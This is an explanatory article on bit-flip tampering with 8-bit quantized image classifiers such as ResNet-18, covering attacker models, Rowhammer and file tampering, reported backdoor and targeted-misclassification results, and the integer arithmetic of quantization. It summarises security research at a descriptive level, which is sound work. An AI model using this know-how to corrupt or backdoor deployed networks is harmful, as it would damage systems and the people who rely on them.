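# Tampering with the Weights of 8-Bit Quantized Neural Networks

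## Stored weights, and who might change them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, which its developers obtain by training it on examples. Anyone who changes the weights changes what the program does. Before shipping a network, developers often convert its weights to 8-bit integers, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. This conversion, called quantization, also changes what tampering can achieve. Altering one bit can make a weight enormous in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, but not in an 8-bit integer, and random changes to 8-bit weights tend to do little damage, though deliberate ones can do a great deal. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, cut the accuracy of an 8-bit image classifier from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing, by changing 13 of its 93 million bits. Changing 100 bits at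 random lowered the same network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

### A network as arithmetic

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which the next layer takes in. To compute one number of its output, a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function. In many classifiers that function is ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one alone. The results are the layer's activations. In symbols:

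a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, f is the simple function and a is the activation. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the bias is 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.35. If someone changes the second weight to 0.25, the total for the same input becomes 1.85, and the error carries into every later layer.

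Weights and biases make up most of a network's parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual practice, in which training then stops and the developer saves the parameters. To use the network, a computer loads the whole model into memory and computes a prediction for each new input. This process, called inference, only reads the parameters. They stay constant in normal operation, so a change in them points to a fault or to tampering. However, some deployed systems continue training on the data they serve, an exception that *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) takes into account.

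### ResNet, ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The network used most often in this research is ResNet, a family of image classifiers from Microsoft Research. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed it because adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. Their plain 34-layer network mislabelled 28.54% of test images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. ResNet has shortcut connections that add the input x of each block of layers to the function F(x) those layers compute. The block's output is then y = F(x) + x, so the block has to learn only a correction to x. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 counts the layers that have weights.

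The last layer of ResNet-18 outputs a score for each of 1,000 labels, and the highest score decides the label. The *resnet18* page for PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for neural networks, lists 11,689,512 parameters, a 44.7 MB file and an accuracy of 69.758%. Processing one image takes about 1.8 billion multiplications and additions, far more than one per weight, because most of the layers are convolutional. They slide a small grid of weights across the image and repeat the same sum at each position. The first layer does this at 112 × 112 positions, so altering one of its weights affects about 12,500 sums per image.

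The 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs introduced in 2009. Its standard subset, ImageNet-1k, dates from 2012 and has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers usually measure accuracy on the validation images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes the subset's classes as a mix of animals, plants, foods, tools and environments. A yearly contest used the subset, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest drew more than fifty institutions.

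CIFAR-10 is much smaller. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Of these, 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 from each class. Networks train quickly on CIFAR-10, so it is convenient for experiments that need many repetitions.

A ruined classifier that always returned "tench", the first label on ImageNet's list, would still be right once in 1,000 times. Abumandour and colleagues define chance accuracy this way, as the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. When all classes are equally common, this equals the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10. An accuracy of 10% is therefore total failure on CIFAR-10 but a hundred times chance on ImageNet.

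### Weights as bits

A computer stores every number as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. At 32 bits per parameter, ResNet-18's 11.7 million parameters fill the 44.7 MB file. At 8 bits each, they take up the 93 million bits in Rakin, He and Fan's experiment. A bit flip turns one stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. How much the number changes depends on the bit's position. For example, 00000101 stands for 5. Flipping the last bit gives 4, and flipping the second from the left gives 69.

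The file stays on a disk until someone starts the program, which copies the weights into memory. *BARE-AI* (2026) lists where they may then be stored: DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, or the smaller SRAM and cache on the processor chip. The processor computes with whatever bits are there. Large computing systems usually have some way to check that data are intact, but Rakin and colleagues point out that phones and other small devices, where compact 8-bit networks are most useful, normally lack an effective one.

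### When tampering can happen

An attacker may tamper with a network before quantization, while its weights are still in full precision. They may slip bad examples into the training data, retrain the network, or publish an altered model for others to download and quantize. Outsourcing makes this easier, since many developers train on rented cloud servers and then run the finished network on a small device. Rounding during quantization may erase a small change, but the attacker may also have designed the change to take effect only after rounding.

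Anyone with write access to the finished quantized file can alter it on the developer's server, in transit or on the user's device. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) lists malicious system software and compromised firmware updates among the routes. Such a person could change any number of bits or replace the whole network. The owner can easily detect a change of even one bit with a cryptographic checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, provided that they recorded the correct value somewhere safe.

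Tampering in memory happens later, after the program has loaded the weights. The file on disk can remain intact, so a check at loading time finds nothing wrong. However, the attacker has to cause physical faults in a chip. The usual method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in a row of memory by repeatedly activating nearby rows. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also lists lasers, disturbances of the supply voltage and electromagnetic interference. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, give two reasons for keeping the number of flips low: physical flipping can be slow, and it causes unusual activity that a monitoring system may detect. Researchers therefore report attacks by the number of flips. This count is a fair measure of difficulty for an attack on memory, but it is close to meaningless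 for an attacker who can rewrite the file.

Memory faults can also corrupt the program's code. *ObfusBFA* (2025) deals with attacks on both weights and code, but attacks on code do not depend on how the network stores its weights.

### What the tampering is for

The crudest aim is to ruin accuracy on all inputs, which researchers call an untargeted attack. Definitions of success vary. Abumandour and colleagues require accuracy to fall to chance. Hong and colleagues call a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits removes more than a tenth of the network's original accuracy, so a ResNet-50 that starts at 76.13% need only drop below about 68.5%. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) notes that an attacker who merely wants to make a system unresponsive has simpler means, such as cutting the power. However, a network at chance accuracy keeps returning labels, and other software may keep acting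 on them. An operator who tests the network on a few dozen pictures with known labels will still notice the damage.

A second aim is to make the network misclassify chosen inputs and still classify the rest correctly. The chosen inputs can be a whole class or a single picture. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, which made it label every ImageNet picture of a hen "goose". Accuracy on the other classes was 59.35%, compared with nearly 70% for an untouched ResNet-18, so this version of the attack was quite noticeable. Bai and colleagues needed an average of 7.37 flips to make an 8-bit ResNet-18 give a single image a label of their choosing. Accuracy on everything else fell by only 0.09%, which an ordinary accuracy test would hardly pick up.

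The attacker may instead plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern called the trigger. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, did this to an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After 84 bit flips, the network assigned 92% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Without the trigger, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.68% in the best case, though it fell further for other target classes. Earlier attackers had mostly inserted backdoors during training, through bad data or retraining. *TBT* shows that a clean training process does not rule out a backdoor if someone can write to memory afterwards.

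### What the attacker knows and can write

Published attacks make widely different assumptions about the attacker, and the number of bit flips an attack needs means little without them. The most common assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture (the arrangement and sizes of the layers) and every weight. In *T-BFA*, Rakin and colleagues also give the attacker a sample of test data and the gradients, which measure how the network's error responds to a small change in each weight, but not the training data. They justify their assumptions by citing other researchers who have extracted weights from running machines through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing or power use. *ObfusBFA* points out that many products use popular open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, and this simpler justification is hard to dispute for a stock ResNet-18.

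The assumption that an attacker knows the weights is less convincing for a private model. *Invisible Hands* (2025) objects that attacks on language models generally assume knowledge of the victim's exact weights and its data, which privacy rules may keep out of reach, and that computing gradients over billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Abumandour and colleagues therefore study an attacker who knows the architecture but none of the weight values. Further training doesn't hinder this attacker, whereas it makes a white-box attacker's copy of the weights out of date. Hong and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the network. An attacker may also know some of the weights. Companies often take a public network, keep its early layers unchanged and retrain only the last ones, so an outsider knows most of the weights of a supposedly private product.

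Write access varies just as much. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker can flip any bit in memory. On real chips, only some cells flip under Rowhammer, and the manufacturing process determines which ones, so the attacker must get the right weights stored in those cells. The weak attacker in *DeepDyve* (2020) flips bits at random positions, which makes the attack resemble an accidental fault.

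Hong and colleagues estimated how an attacker's knowledge and write access affect the chance that one bit flip removes more than a tenth of a network's accuracy. They used VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, with 32-bit floating-point weights. An attacker who knows the weights and can flip any bit succeeds almost every time. One who can choose the bit position but does not know the weights succeeds in up to 42.1% of attempts. For an attacker who cannot choose where the flip lands, their cautious estimate is 1.32%, whether or not the attacker knows the weights. These percentages do not apply to 8-bit networks, where single flips do much less damage, but knowing the weights still helps only an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. The two results of Rakin, He and Fan therefore describe opposite extremes, with 13 flips chosen by an attacker who knows the weights and can flip any bit,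 and 100 random flips by one who has neither advantage.

### Adversarial examples

Tampering with weights is easy to confuse with a better-known attack, the adversarial example, which is an input that leads an intact network to a wrong label, such as a photograph with a faint layer of calculated noise. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* notes that both attacks aim at misclassification, one by modifying the input and the other by modifying the parameters or the computation.

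Someone who makes adversarial examples needs control over the pictures but no access to the machine, and typically has to design the noise for each picture separately, as Rakin and colleagues note in *T-BFA*. Someone who changes weights needs access to the file or memory that holds them, but only once, and the change then applies to unaltered pictures from any user. A backdoor requires both altered weights and a trigger in the input. The attacks also call for different defences, since screening pictures for suspicious noise cannot reveal a changed weight and a checksum of the weights cannot detect an adversarial example.

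## How 8-bit quantization works and why it is used for deployment

Eight bits can form only 256 patterns, so an 8-bit network can only approximate a weight such as 0.3172. It stores a whole number, called the code, and software multiplies the code by a separately stored real number, called the scale, to get roughly the original weight back. Thousands of weights can share one scale, so the scales take up very little space. Google's software for phones still follows a version of this idea from 2017. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues designed it in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* so that a phone's processor could run an entire image classifier on integers, without floating-point arithmetic.

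### From weights to codes

One formula connects the stored integers with the real numbers they stand for:

r = S(q − Z)

Here r is the real value, q is the code, S is the scale and Z is the zero-point, the code for a real value of 0. Jacob and colleagues wanted zero to have an exact code because convolutional layers often pad the edges of an image with zeros. An inexact zero would add an error all along the border.

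LiteRT, formerly called TensorFlow Lite, is Google's software for running networks on phones and other small devices. Its specification for hardware developers, the *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, sets Z to 0 for weights. This is called symmetric quantization, and it shortens the formula to r = s × q, where s is the scale of the weights. Weight codes run from −127 to 127, although 8 bits could also hold −128. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, a survey from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) consider the loss of one value in 256 insignificant.

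To find the scale, the conversion program usually takes the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and divides it by 127. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635. Then s = 0.005, and the program divides every weight in the layer by 0.005 and rounds to the nearest whole number:

| Weight | Divided by 0.005 | Code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127 | 127 | 0.635 | 0 |
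| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3172 | 63.44 | 63 | 0.315 | −0.0022 |
| −0.0468 | −9.36 | −9 | −0.045 | +0.0018 |
| −0.25 | −50 | −50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.0021 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | −0.0021 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.0025 here. That hardly matters for a weight of 0.3172, but the weight of 0.0021 becomes zero. Slightly different weights can also round to the same code, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule can plan for this before quantization.

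Memory holds each code in two's complement, the usual encoding of signed integers. The top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The code 100 is therefore 01100100, since 64 + 32 + 4 = 100. The code −50 is 11001110, since −128 + 64 + 8 + 4 + 2 = −50. The top bit is called the sign bit because it is 1 in every negative code and 0 in every other code.

### One layer in integer arithmetic

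The earlier example layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 0.5 and −0.25, adds a bias of 0.1 and gets 0.35. With s = 0.005, the weight codes are 100 and −50. The inputs also need codes. They are usually activations from an earlier layer, and after ReLU they are never negative, so a range centred on zero would waste half of the codes. Google therefore allows activations to have any zero-point from −128 to 127. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero-point of −128, the codes cover the values from 0 to 5.1, and the inputs 2 and 3 get the codes −28 and 22.

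The processor multiplies the codes and adds up the products:

100 × (−28) + (−50) × 22 = −3,900

This sum still contains the activations' zero-point. To remove it, the processor subtracts the zero-point times the sum of the weight codes, which is −128 × 50 = −6,400, and gets 2,500. The correction depends only on constants, so software can compute it before the first image arrives. A nonzero zero-point for the weights would require another correction that changed with every input. Google gives this extra computation as the reason for fixing the weights' zero-point at 0.

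Products of 8-bit codes can be too large for 8 bits, so the processor adds them in a 32-bit integer called the accumulator. The longest sums in ResNet-18 have 4,608 products and cannot exceed about 75 million, while an int32 can hold about 2.1 billion. Excluding the weight code −128 also speeds up the addition on phone processors. Without it, no product is larger than 127 × 128 = 16,256, so Jacob and colleagues could add two products in a 16-bit register, whose limit is 32,767, before passing the result to the accumulator. If −128 were allowed, two products of −128 × −128 would add up to 32,768, which exceeds that limit by one.

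Next, the bias is added as an int32 with a zero-point of 0 and a scale equal to the weight scale times the input scale, here 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. A bias of 0.1 becomes 1,000, which the processor can add directly to the accumulator. The total is 3,500, which represents 3,500 × 0.0001 = 0.35, the same result as before. Jacob and colleagues give biases 32 bits because each bias is added to many outputs, so a rounding error in it would shift them all in the same direction. Biases are a tiny fraction of the parameters, so 32-bit biases use little extra memory, but their wider range raises a separate security question.

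The next layer expects 8-bit inputs, so the processor has to shrink the total. It multiplies the total by

M = S₁S₂ / S₃

where S₁ and S₂ are the scales of the weights and inputs and S₃ is the scale of the output. If S₃ is 0.01, then M is 0.01, and 3,500 becomes 35. M is not an integer, but the processor can still avoid floating-point arithmetic. Jacob and colleagues write M as 2⁻ⁿ × M₀, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1. In this case M₀ is 0.64 and n is 6. Software stores 0.64 × 2³¹, rounded to the integer 1,374,389,535. The processor multiplies the total by that integer and shifts the result right by 37 bits, which divides it by 2³⁷. Sophgo's *Quantization*, a chapter of a chip maker's manual, explains the same method and notes that its chips generally use a 32-bit or an 8-bit multiplier, with the wider one closer to the true scale but slower. Rounding needs care here: Jacob and colleagues found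 that always rounding ties upward noticeably hurt accuracy, because the small errors all had the same sign.

Finally, the processor adds the output's zero-point and clips the result to the 8-bit range. With a zero-point of −128, the output code is 35 − 128 = −93. A total of −3,500 would give −163, which the processor would clip to −128, the code for 0. Clipping therefore applies ReLU without extra computation. Any value above 2.55 would be clipped to 127, the code for 2.55 in this layer.

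In a quantized ResNet, each shortcut connection adds two arrays that generally have different scales, so the processor must first convert one to the other's scale and then rescale the sum. The addition therefore takes more computation in integers than in floating point.

Developers can also quantize only the weights. The file then holds 8-bit codes, which software multiplies by their scales before computing in floating point. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes this arrangement and describes it as common in research on bit flips. A flipped bit changes a stored weight code by the same amount whether or not the activations are quantized, but only networks with quantized activations clip each layer's output to a fixed 8-bit range.

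### Converting a trained network

The simplest way to get an 8-bit network is to train an ordinary one and then convert it, which is called post-training quantization. The conversion needs no labels or further training, but it does need a sample of typical inputs if the developer also wants to quantize activations.

Conversion often starts with batch normalization, a step that many networks, including ResNet, apply after each convolution to keep the numbers in a steady range. During training, it subtracts a mean from each channel's results, divides them by their spread, and applies a learned multiplier and offset. (A channel is the set of results that one grid of weights produces as it slides over the image.) Once training ends, these quantities are constants, so the developer can merge them into the convolution:

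w_fold = γw / √(σ² + ε)

Here w is the original weight, γ is the learned multiplier, σ² is the average variance of the channel's results, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and the offset go into the bias. Folding saves a step during inference and changes the network's output only through rounding.

Folding batch normalization into the weights can cause trouble once the weights become integers, because every channel has its own γ and σ. Jacob and colleagues saw ranges that differed by more than a factor of 100 between channels of the same layer. Suppose the largest weight is 0.635 in one channel and 0.00635 in another. With a shared scale of 0.005, every weight in the smaller channel becomes −1, 0 or 1. A single unusually large weight has a similar effect because it increases the scale for all the others.

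The remedy is to give each channel its own scale. In this example, the smaller channel would get s = 0.00005 and could use the full range of codes. Per-channel scales hardly slow the computation, because each sum involves the weights of only one channel, so the processor can still add integers and apply the scale at the end. Wu and colleagues compared both options on EfficientNet-b0, a compact image classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.85% to 12.93% with one scale per layer and folded batch normalization, but only to 76.72% with one scale per channel. The 2017 scheme did not have per-channel scales, but Google now specifies them for convolutions. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* and the specification by oneAPI, an industry programming standard, also include the usual combination of per-channel scales for weights and per-tensor scales (one for a whole array) for activations.

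Choosing a range for activations is harder because they depend on the input. The developer runs sample images through the network and records each layer's activations, a process called calibration. Setting the limit at the largest recorded value avoids clipping any of them, but a few extreme values can make the steps too coarse for the rest. A percentile limit, such as 99.99%, clips the extremes to make the steps finer. Entropy calibration picks the range that loses the least information about the distribution of the values.

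The choice of calibration method can decide whether the converted network works at all. When Wu and colleagues calibrated Inception v4, a large image classifier, using the maximum, its accuracy fell from 79.71% to 0.12%, about as low as random guessing. Entropy calibration gave 79.60%. The method made little difference for ResNet-50, which reached 75.82% with the maximum and 76.05% with entropy. No method was best for every network. For weights, though, the maximum was good enough for every network, provided each channel had its own scale.

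If accuracy is still too low, the developer can keep the most sensitive layers in floating point. MobileNet v1, a classifier designed for phones, scored 69.51% with maximum calibration and all 28 layers quantized, but 71.50% when Wu and colleagues kept two of them in floating point. A chip without floating-point hardware can't run such layers efficiently.

### Quantization-aware training

Some networks lose too much accuracy when they are converted after training, so their developers use quantization-aware training, which trains a network to tolerate rounding. The weights stay in floating point during training, but the program rounds the weights and activations in each prediction as the finished network will. The error that training reduces therefore includes the error from rounding.

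Rounding interferes with gradient-based training because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change its code, so the gradient is zero. The common solution, called the straight-through estimator, ignores rounding when computing gradients but sets them to zero for values outside the quantization range. Small updates to a weight can then add up until its code changes. Jacob and colleagues found it useful to leave activations unrounded for the first 50,000 to 2 million training steps, while their ranges were still shifting quickly. Wu and colleagues started from a network they had already trained and calibrated, and recommend training it further for about a tenth of the original schedule.

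Quantization-aware training is still far more work than post-training conversion, and it requires labelled training data. It is rarely worth the trouble for ResNet at 8 bits. Compact networks benefit more because they have fewer spare weights to absorb the errors. In tests by Wu and colleagues, MobileNet v1 had an accuracy of 71.88% before quantization, 70.39% with the best post-training method, and 72.07% with quantization-aware training. For EfficientNet-b0, quantization-aware training raised accuracy to 76.95%, from 72.06% with the best post-training method. Both networks ended slightly above their original accuracy, but Wu and colleagues attribute such gains to the additional training or to chance, not to quantization.

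Lower bit widths also require retraining, and accuracy may still drop. Jacob and colleagues trained MobileNets to recognize facial attributes and varied the number of bits per weight, keeping activations at 8 bits. Average precision fell relative to floating point by 0.9% with 8-bit weights, 3.1% with 5-bit weights and 11.4% with 4-bit weights.

### The cost in accuracy

Rakin and colleagues converted the weights of four standard ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits without retraining, using one scale per layer. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.76% to 69.50%, and ResNet-50's from 76.15% to 75.84%. The largest drop was 0.42 percentage points, for the older network AlexNet. On the 50,000 validation images, ResNet-50's drop means about 155 more mistakes.

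The wider survey by Wu and colleagues gives almost the same figure for ResNet-50 with one scale per layer, 75.84%, down from 76.16%. It also separates the effects of the choices described above. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, and the two weight-only columns include folded batch normalization.

| Network | Original | 8-bit weights, one scale per layer | 8-bit weights, one scale per channel | 8-bit weights and activations, best calibration | The same after quantization-aware training |
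|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 | 75.84 | 76.14 | 76.05 | 76.85 |
| MobileNet v1 | 71.88 | 66.88 | 71.59 | 70.39 | 72.07 |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.88 | 70.21 | 71.61 | 71.14 | 71.56 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 76.85 | 12.93 | 76.72 | 72.06 | 76.95 |

With per-channel scales, rounding only the weights lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by just 0.02 points, or ten images. Rounding the activations as well lowers it by another 0.09 points. For EfficientNet-b0, rounding the activations causes nearly all of the loss of almost five points. A report that 8-bit quantization is harmless therefore needs to specify whether the activations were quantized as well as the weights.

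Jacob and colleagues measured a larger drop in accuracy for ResNet-50, from 76.4% to 74.9%, even though they used quantization-aware training. Two differences may explain part of the gap. They used one scale for each array of weights and ran the whole network on integers, including the shortcut additions. Wu and colleagues gave each channel its own scale and quantized only the inputs of expensive operations, such as convolutions, leaving most other steps in floating point. A phone that runs the full integer scheme could therefore lose more accuracy than the networks in the survey did, although per-channel scales should narrow the difference.

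Research on bit flips mostly reports starting accuracies for networks in which only the weights are quantized, like those of Rakin and colleagues. Quantizing the activations too changes a ResNet's accuracy by at most one or two percentage points, which is small compared with a drop to 0.1%. The difference would matter more for a MobileNet or an EfficientNet, where careless conversion to 8 bits can by itself lower accuracy as much as an attack.

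### Memory, speed and energy

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their memory use by about three quarters. Rakin and colleagues count 204,456,256 bits of 8-bit weights in ResNet-50, or about 25.6 million weights. These take up about 102 MB in 32-bit floating point and 26 MB in int8. Scales and 32-bit biases add a little to the int8 figure. Smaller weights also reduce traffic between memory and processor, which often limits speed.

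The speedup from 8-bit arithmetic depends on the chip. According to Wu and colleagues, NVIDIA's Turing graphics processors can perform up to 16 times as many int8 operations per second as 32-bit floating-point operations. They can perform only twice as many as with 16-bit floating point, which many developers would use instead. These are peak rates, and a whole network rarely reaches them. Operations limited mainly by memory bandwidth can run at most four times as fast as with 32-bit numbers, because the data is a quarter of the size.

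Jacob and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to about two times on phones. On a slower, power-saving core of the Snapdragon 835, the processor in Google's Pixel 2, their largest face detector took 711 milliseconds per image, and the int8 version took 372. On a fast core, the time fell from 337 to 154 milliseconds, while precision dropped from 68% to 66%. A detector a quarter as wide went from 44 to 28 milliseconds, or from about 23 to 36 images per second. Other networks gained less, such as a large object detector whose time on the slow core fell by only 12%, from 778 to 687 milliseconds. The gain was also smaller on the older Snapdragon 821, whose floating-point arithmetic was better optimized.

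Developers can use the time saved to run a larger network. At 33 milliseconds per image, the limit for 30 images per second, int8 MobileNets on the slow core were about 10% more accurate than floating-point ones that ran equally fast. A quantized network can therefore be the more accurate choice on a device with a fixed time limit, even though quantization is usually described as slightly reducing accuracy.

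The evidence for energy savings is weaker. Jacob and colleagues timed their networks but did not measure power consumption. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, a guide to the company's inference software TensorRT, lists better energy efficiency among the benefits of quantization but gives no figure. Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise say that narrow integer operations use less energy than 32-bit floating point. Quantization plausibly saves energy, since the processor moves and multiplies fewer bits, but these sources do not establish how much it would save on a phone running a ResNet.

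### Where int8 stands in 2026

Int8 remains a standard format on small devices. Google's specification lists int8 requirements for every operation it covers, from convolution to the final calculation of probabilities. Int8 may be the only practical choice on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. Shalby and colleagues point out that these chips and some fixed-function accelerators may lack floating-point support entirely, which would also rule out 8-bit floating point. TinyMind's *Int8 Affine Quantization* documents a small software library that uses the usual int8 weights and activations, int32 accumulators and integer rescaling.

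Makers of edge accelerators, chips that run networks inside cameras and similar devices, have begun to support integers narrower than 8 bits. BrainChip's QuantizeML toolkit uses 8 bits by default. It also supports 4-bit weights and activations, and its example keeps the first layer's weights at 8 bits to preserve accuracy.

Int8 is no longer the only low-precision format available for neural networks in cars. Zhang and colleagues cite Tesla's self-driving chip, which stores all network weights as 8-bit integers. NVIDIA's *TensorRT Release Properties* lists both int8 and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, for its Thor automotive chip. In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) added NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, to the same chip's documentation.

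The change has gone furthest in data centres, where much of the work is running large language models. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* covers vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving these models. According to Red Hat, vLLM supports int8 weights and activations on four older generations of NVIDIA processors and on several AMD ones, but not on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Red Hat attributes this to missing software routines and advises customers to use FP8 or NVFP4. vLLM's *INT8 W8A8* includes a similar warning.

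Hardware is also part of the explanation. Chen (2026) compared NVIDIA's published specifications and found that the B200 performs int8 and FP8 operations at the same rate, whereas the B300 performs FP8 operations about 30 times faster than int8 operations. Better software could therefore restore full-speed int8 on the B200, but there would be little reason to use int8 on the B300. Even on Blackwell, the withdrawal is not complete, since vLLM's *Int8 Quantization*, a guide for image-generating models, lists int8 as supported.

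Data centres also still use integers to store weights. Red Hat lists 4-bit integer weights with 16-bit activations for NVIDIA processors from Ampere, introduced in 2020, to Blackwell. For consumer graphics cards, NVIDIA's *TensorRT-RTX 1.3 Support Matrix* lists weight-only int8 and int4 from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, as well as FP8 on the newer cards.

This documentation describes what developers can run but gives little information about how many of them do. It suggests that an int8 ResNet is now more typical of a phone, a camera or a car than of a new data-centre processor. The difference between int8 and FP8 matters for tampering because FP8 is as compact but has an exponent. In the version NVIDIA supports, four of the eight bits form the exponent, so flipping the highest of them can change a weight by a factor of 256.

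## What the arithmetic says about a tampered integer

An int8 code has no exponent, so a flipped bit can only raise or lower a weight by a fixed amount. The encoding and the scale determine that amount exactly, so one can list the possible changes without an experiment.

### The eight possible flips

Let b₇ be the sign bit of a code and b₀ its last bit. With scale s, the weight is

w = s × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀)

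Flipping one bit adds or removes one term of this sum and leaves the other seven alone. Flipping bit k therefore changes the weight by

Δw = ±2ᵏ × s

Changing a 0 to a 1 in bits 0 to 6 raises the weight, and changing a 1 to a 0 lowers it. Flipping the sign bit has the opposite effect because its term is negative. The table shows the result of flipping each bit of the code 40 (00101000), which represents a weight of 0.20 at the earlier example's scale of 0.005.

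| Flipped bit | New bits | New code | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00101001 | 41 | 0.205 | +0.005 |
| 1 | 00101010 | 42 | 0.21 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 00101100 | 44 | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 00100000 | 32 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 00111000 | 56 | 0.28 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 00001000 | 8 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 01101000 | 104 | 0.52 | +0.32 |
| 7 (sign) | 10101000 | −88 | −0.44 | −0.64 |

The largest change is 128s, here 0.64, about the size of the largest weight the layer can hold (127s, or 0.635). The new weight also stays within the range the codes can represent. *MCEL* (2026) gives the same limit for evenly spaced codes of any width, where the error is a whole number of steps and the result is always another value in the set.

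Flipping the sign bit usually changes a weight's magnitude as well as its sign. It turns 0.20 into −0.44, for example. The closer a code is to zero, the further from zero it ends up, so 1 becomes −127 and −1 becomes 127, while the largest code, 127, becomes −1. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes this as a notable drawback of two's complement. Most trained weights are small, and *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) treats them as roughly normally distributed around zero, with long tails. A sign-bit flip therefore usually turns a small weight into one of the largest in its layer.

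The changes from several flips in one weight add up, so even flipping all eight bits cannot change it by more than 255s. A single flip can reach only eight of the 255 other codes, which may not include the nearest ones. *DeepNcode* (2024) gives a 4-bit example in which changing 7 to 6 takes one flip and changing −7 to −6 takes two. In int8, going from 0 to −1 takes all eight, because 00000000 becomes 11111111. A small, precise change may therefore need more flips than a large one.

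### The same flip in floating point

A 32-bit floating-point number has three parts: a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent e and a 23-bit mantissa m. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

x = ±1.m × 2^(e − 127)

The mantissa holds the binary digits after the leading 1, and the exponent sets the scale. For example, 0.2 is 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100. Flipping the top bit of the stored exponent adds 128, which changes the value from 0.2 to 1.6 × 2¹²⁵, or about 6.8 × 10³⁷.

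| Flipped bit of 0.2 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.2 |
| Exponent, highest bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent, second-highest bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 0.4 |
| Mantissa, highest bit | 0.1375 |
| Mantissa, lowest bit | 0.2, to seven decimal places |

*RangeGuard* (2026) calculates how much a single flipped bit can change a floating-point number. Flipping the sign bit changes the number by twice its size, and flipping a mantissa bit changes it by at most half its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a factor that is 2 for the lowest bit and is squared for each higher bit (4, 16, 256 and so on), up to 2¹²⁸ for the top bit.

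Only one of the 32 bits is dangerous in this way for a typical weight. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and flipping any other bit leaves such a number below 2. Larger weights have more of these dangerous bits. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) gives the example of a weight of 2, where flipping any one of three lower exponent bits raises the value to 131,072 or more. For a weight between 1 and 2, flipping the top exponent bit produces infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), neither of which int8 can represent.

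In a simulation by Rakin and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight could make a floating-point ResNet-18 useless on ImageNet. No bit flip in an int8 weight can change the weight's value by as much as that exponent flip does.

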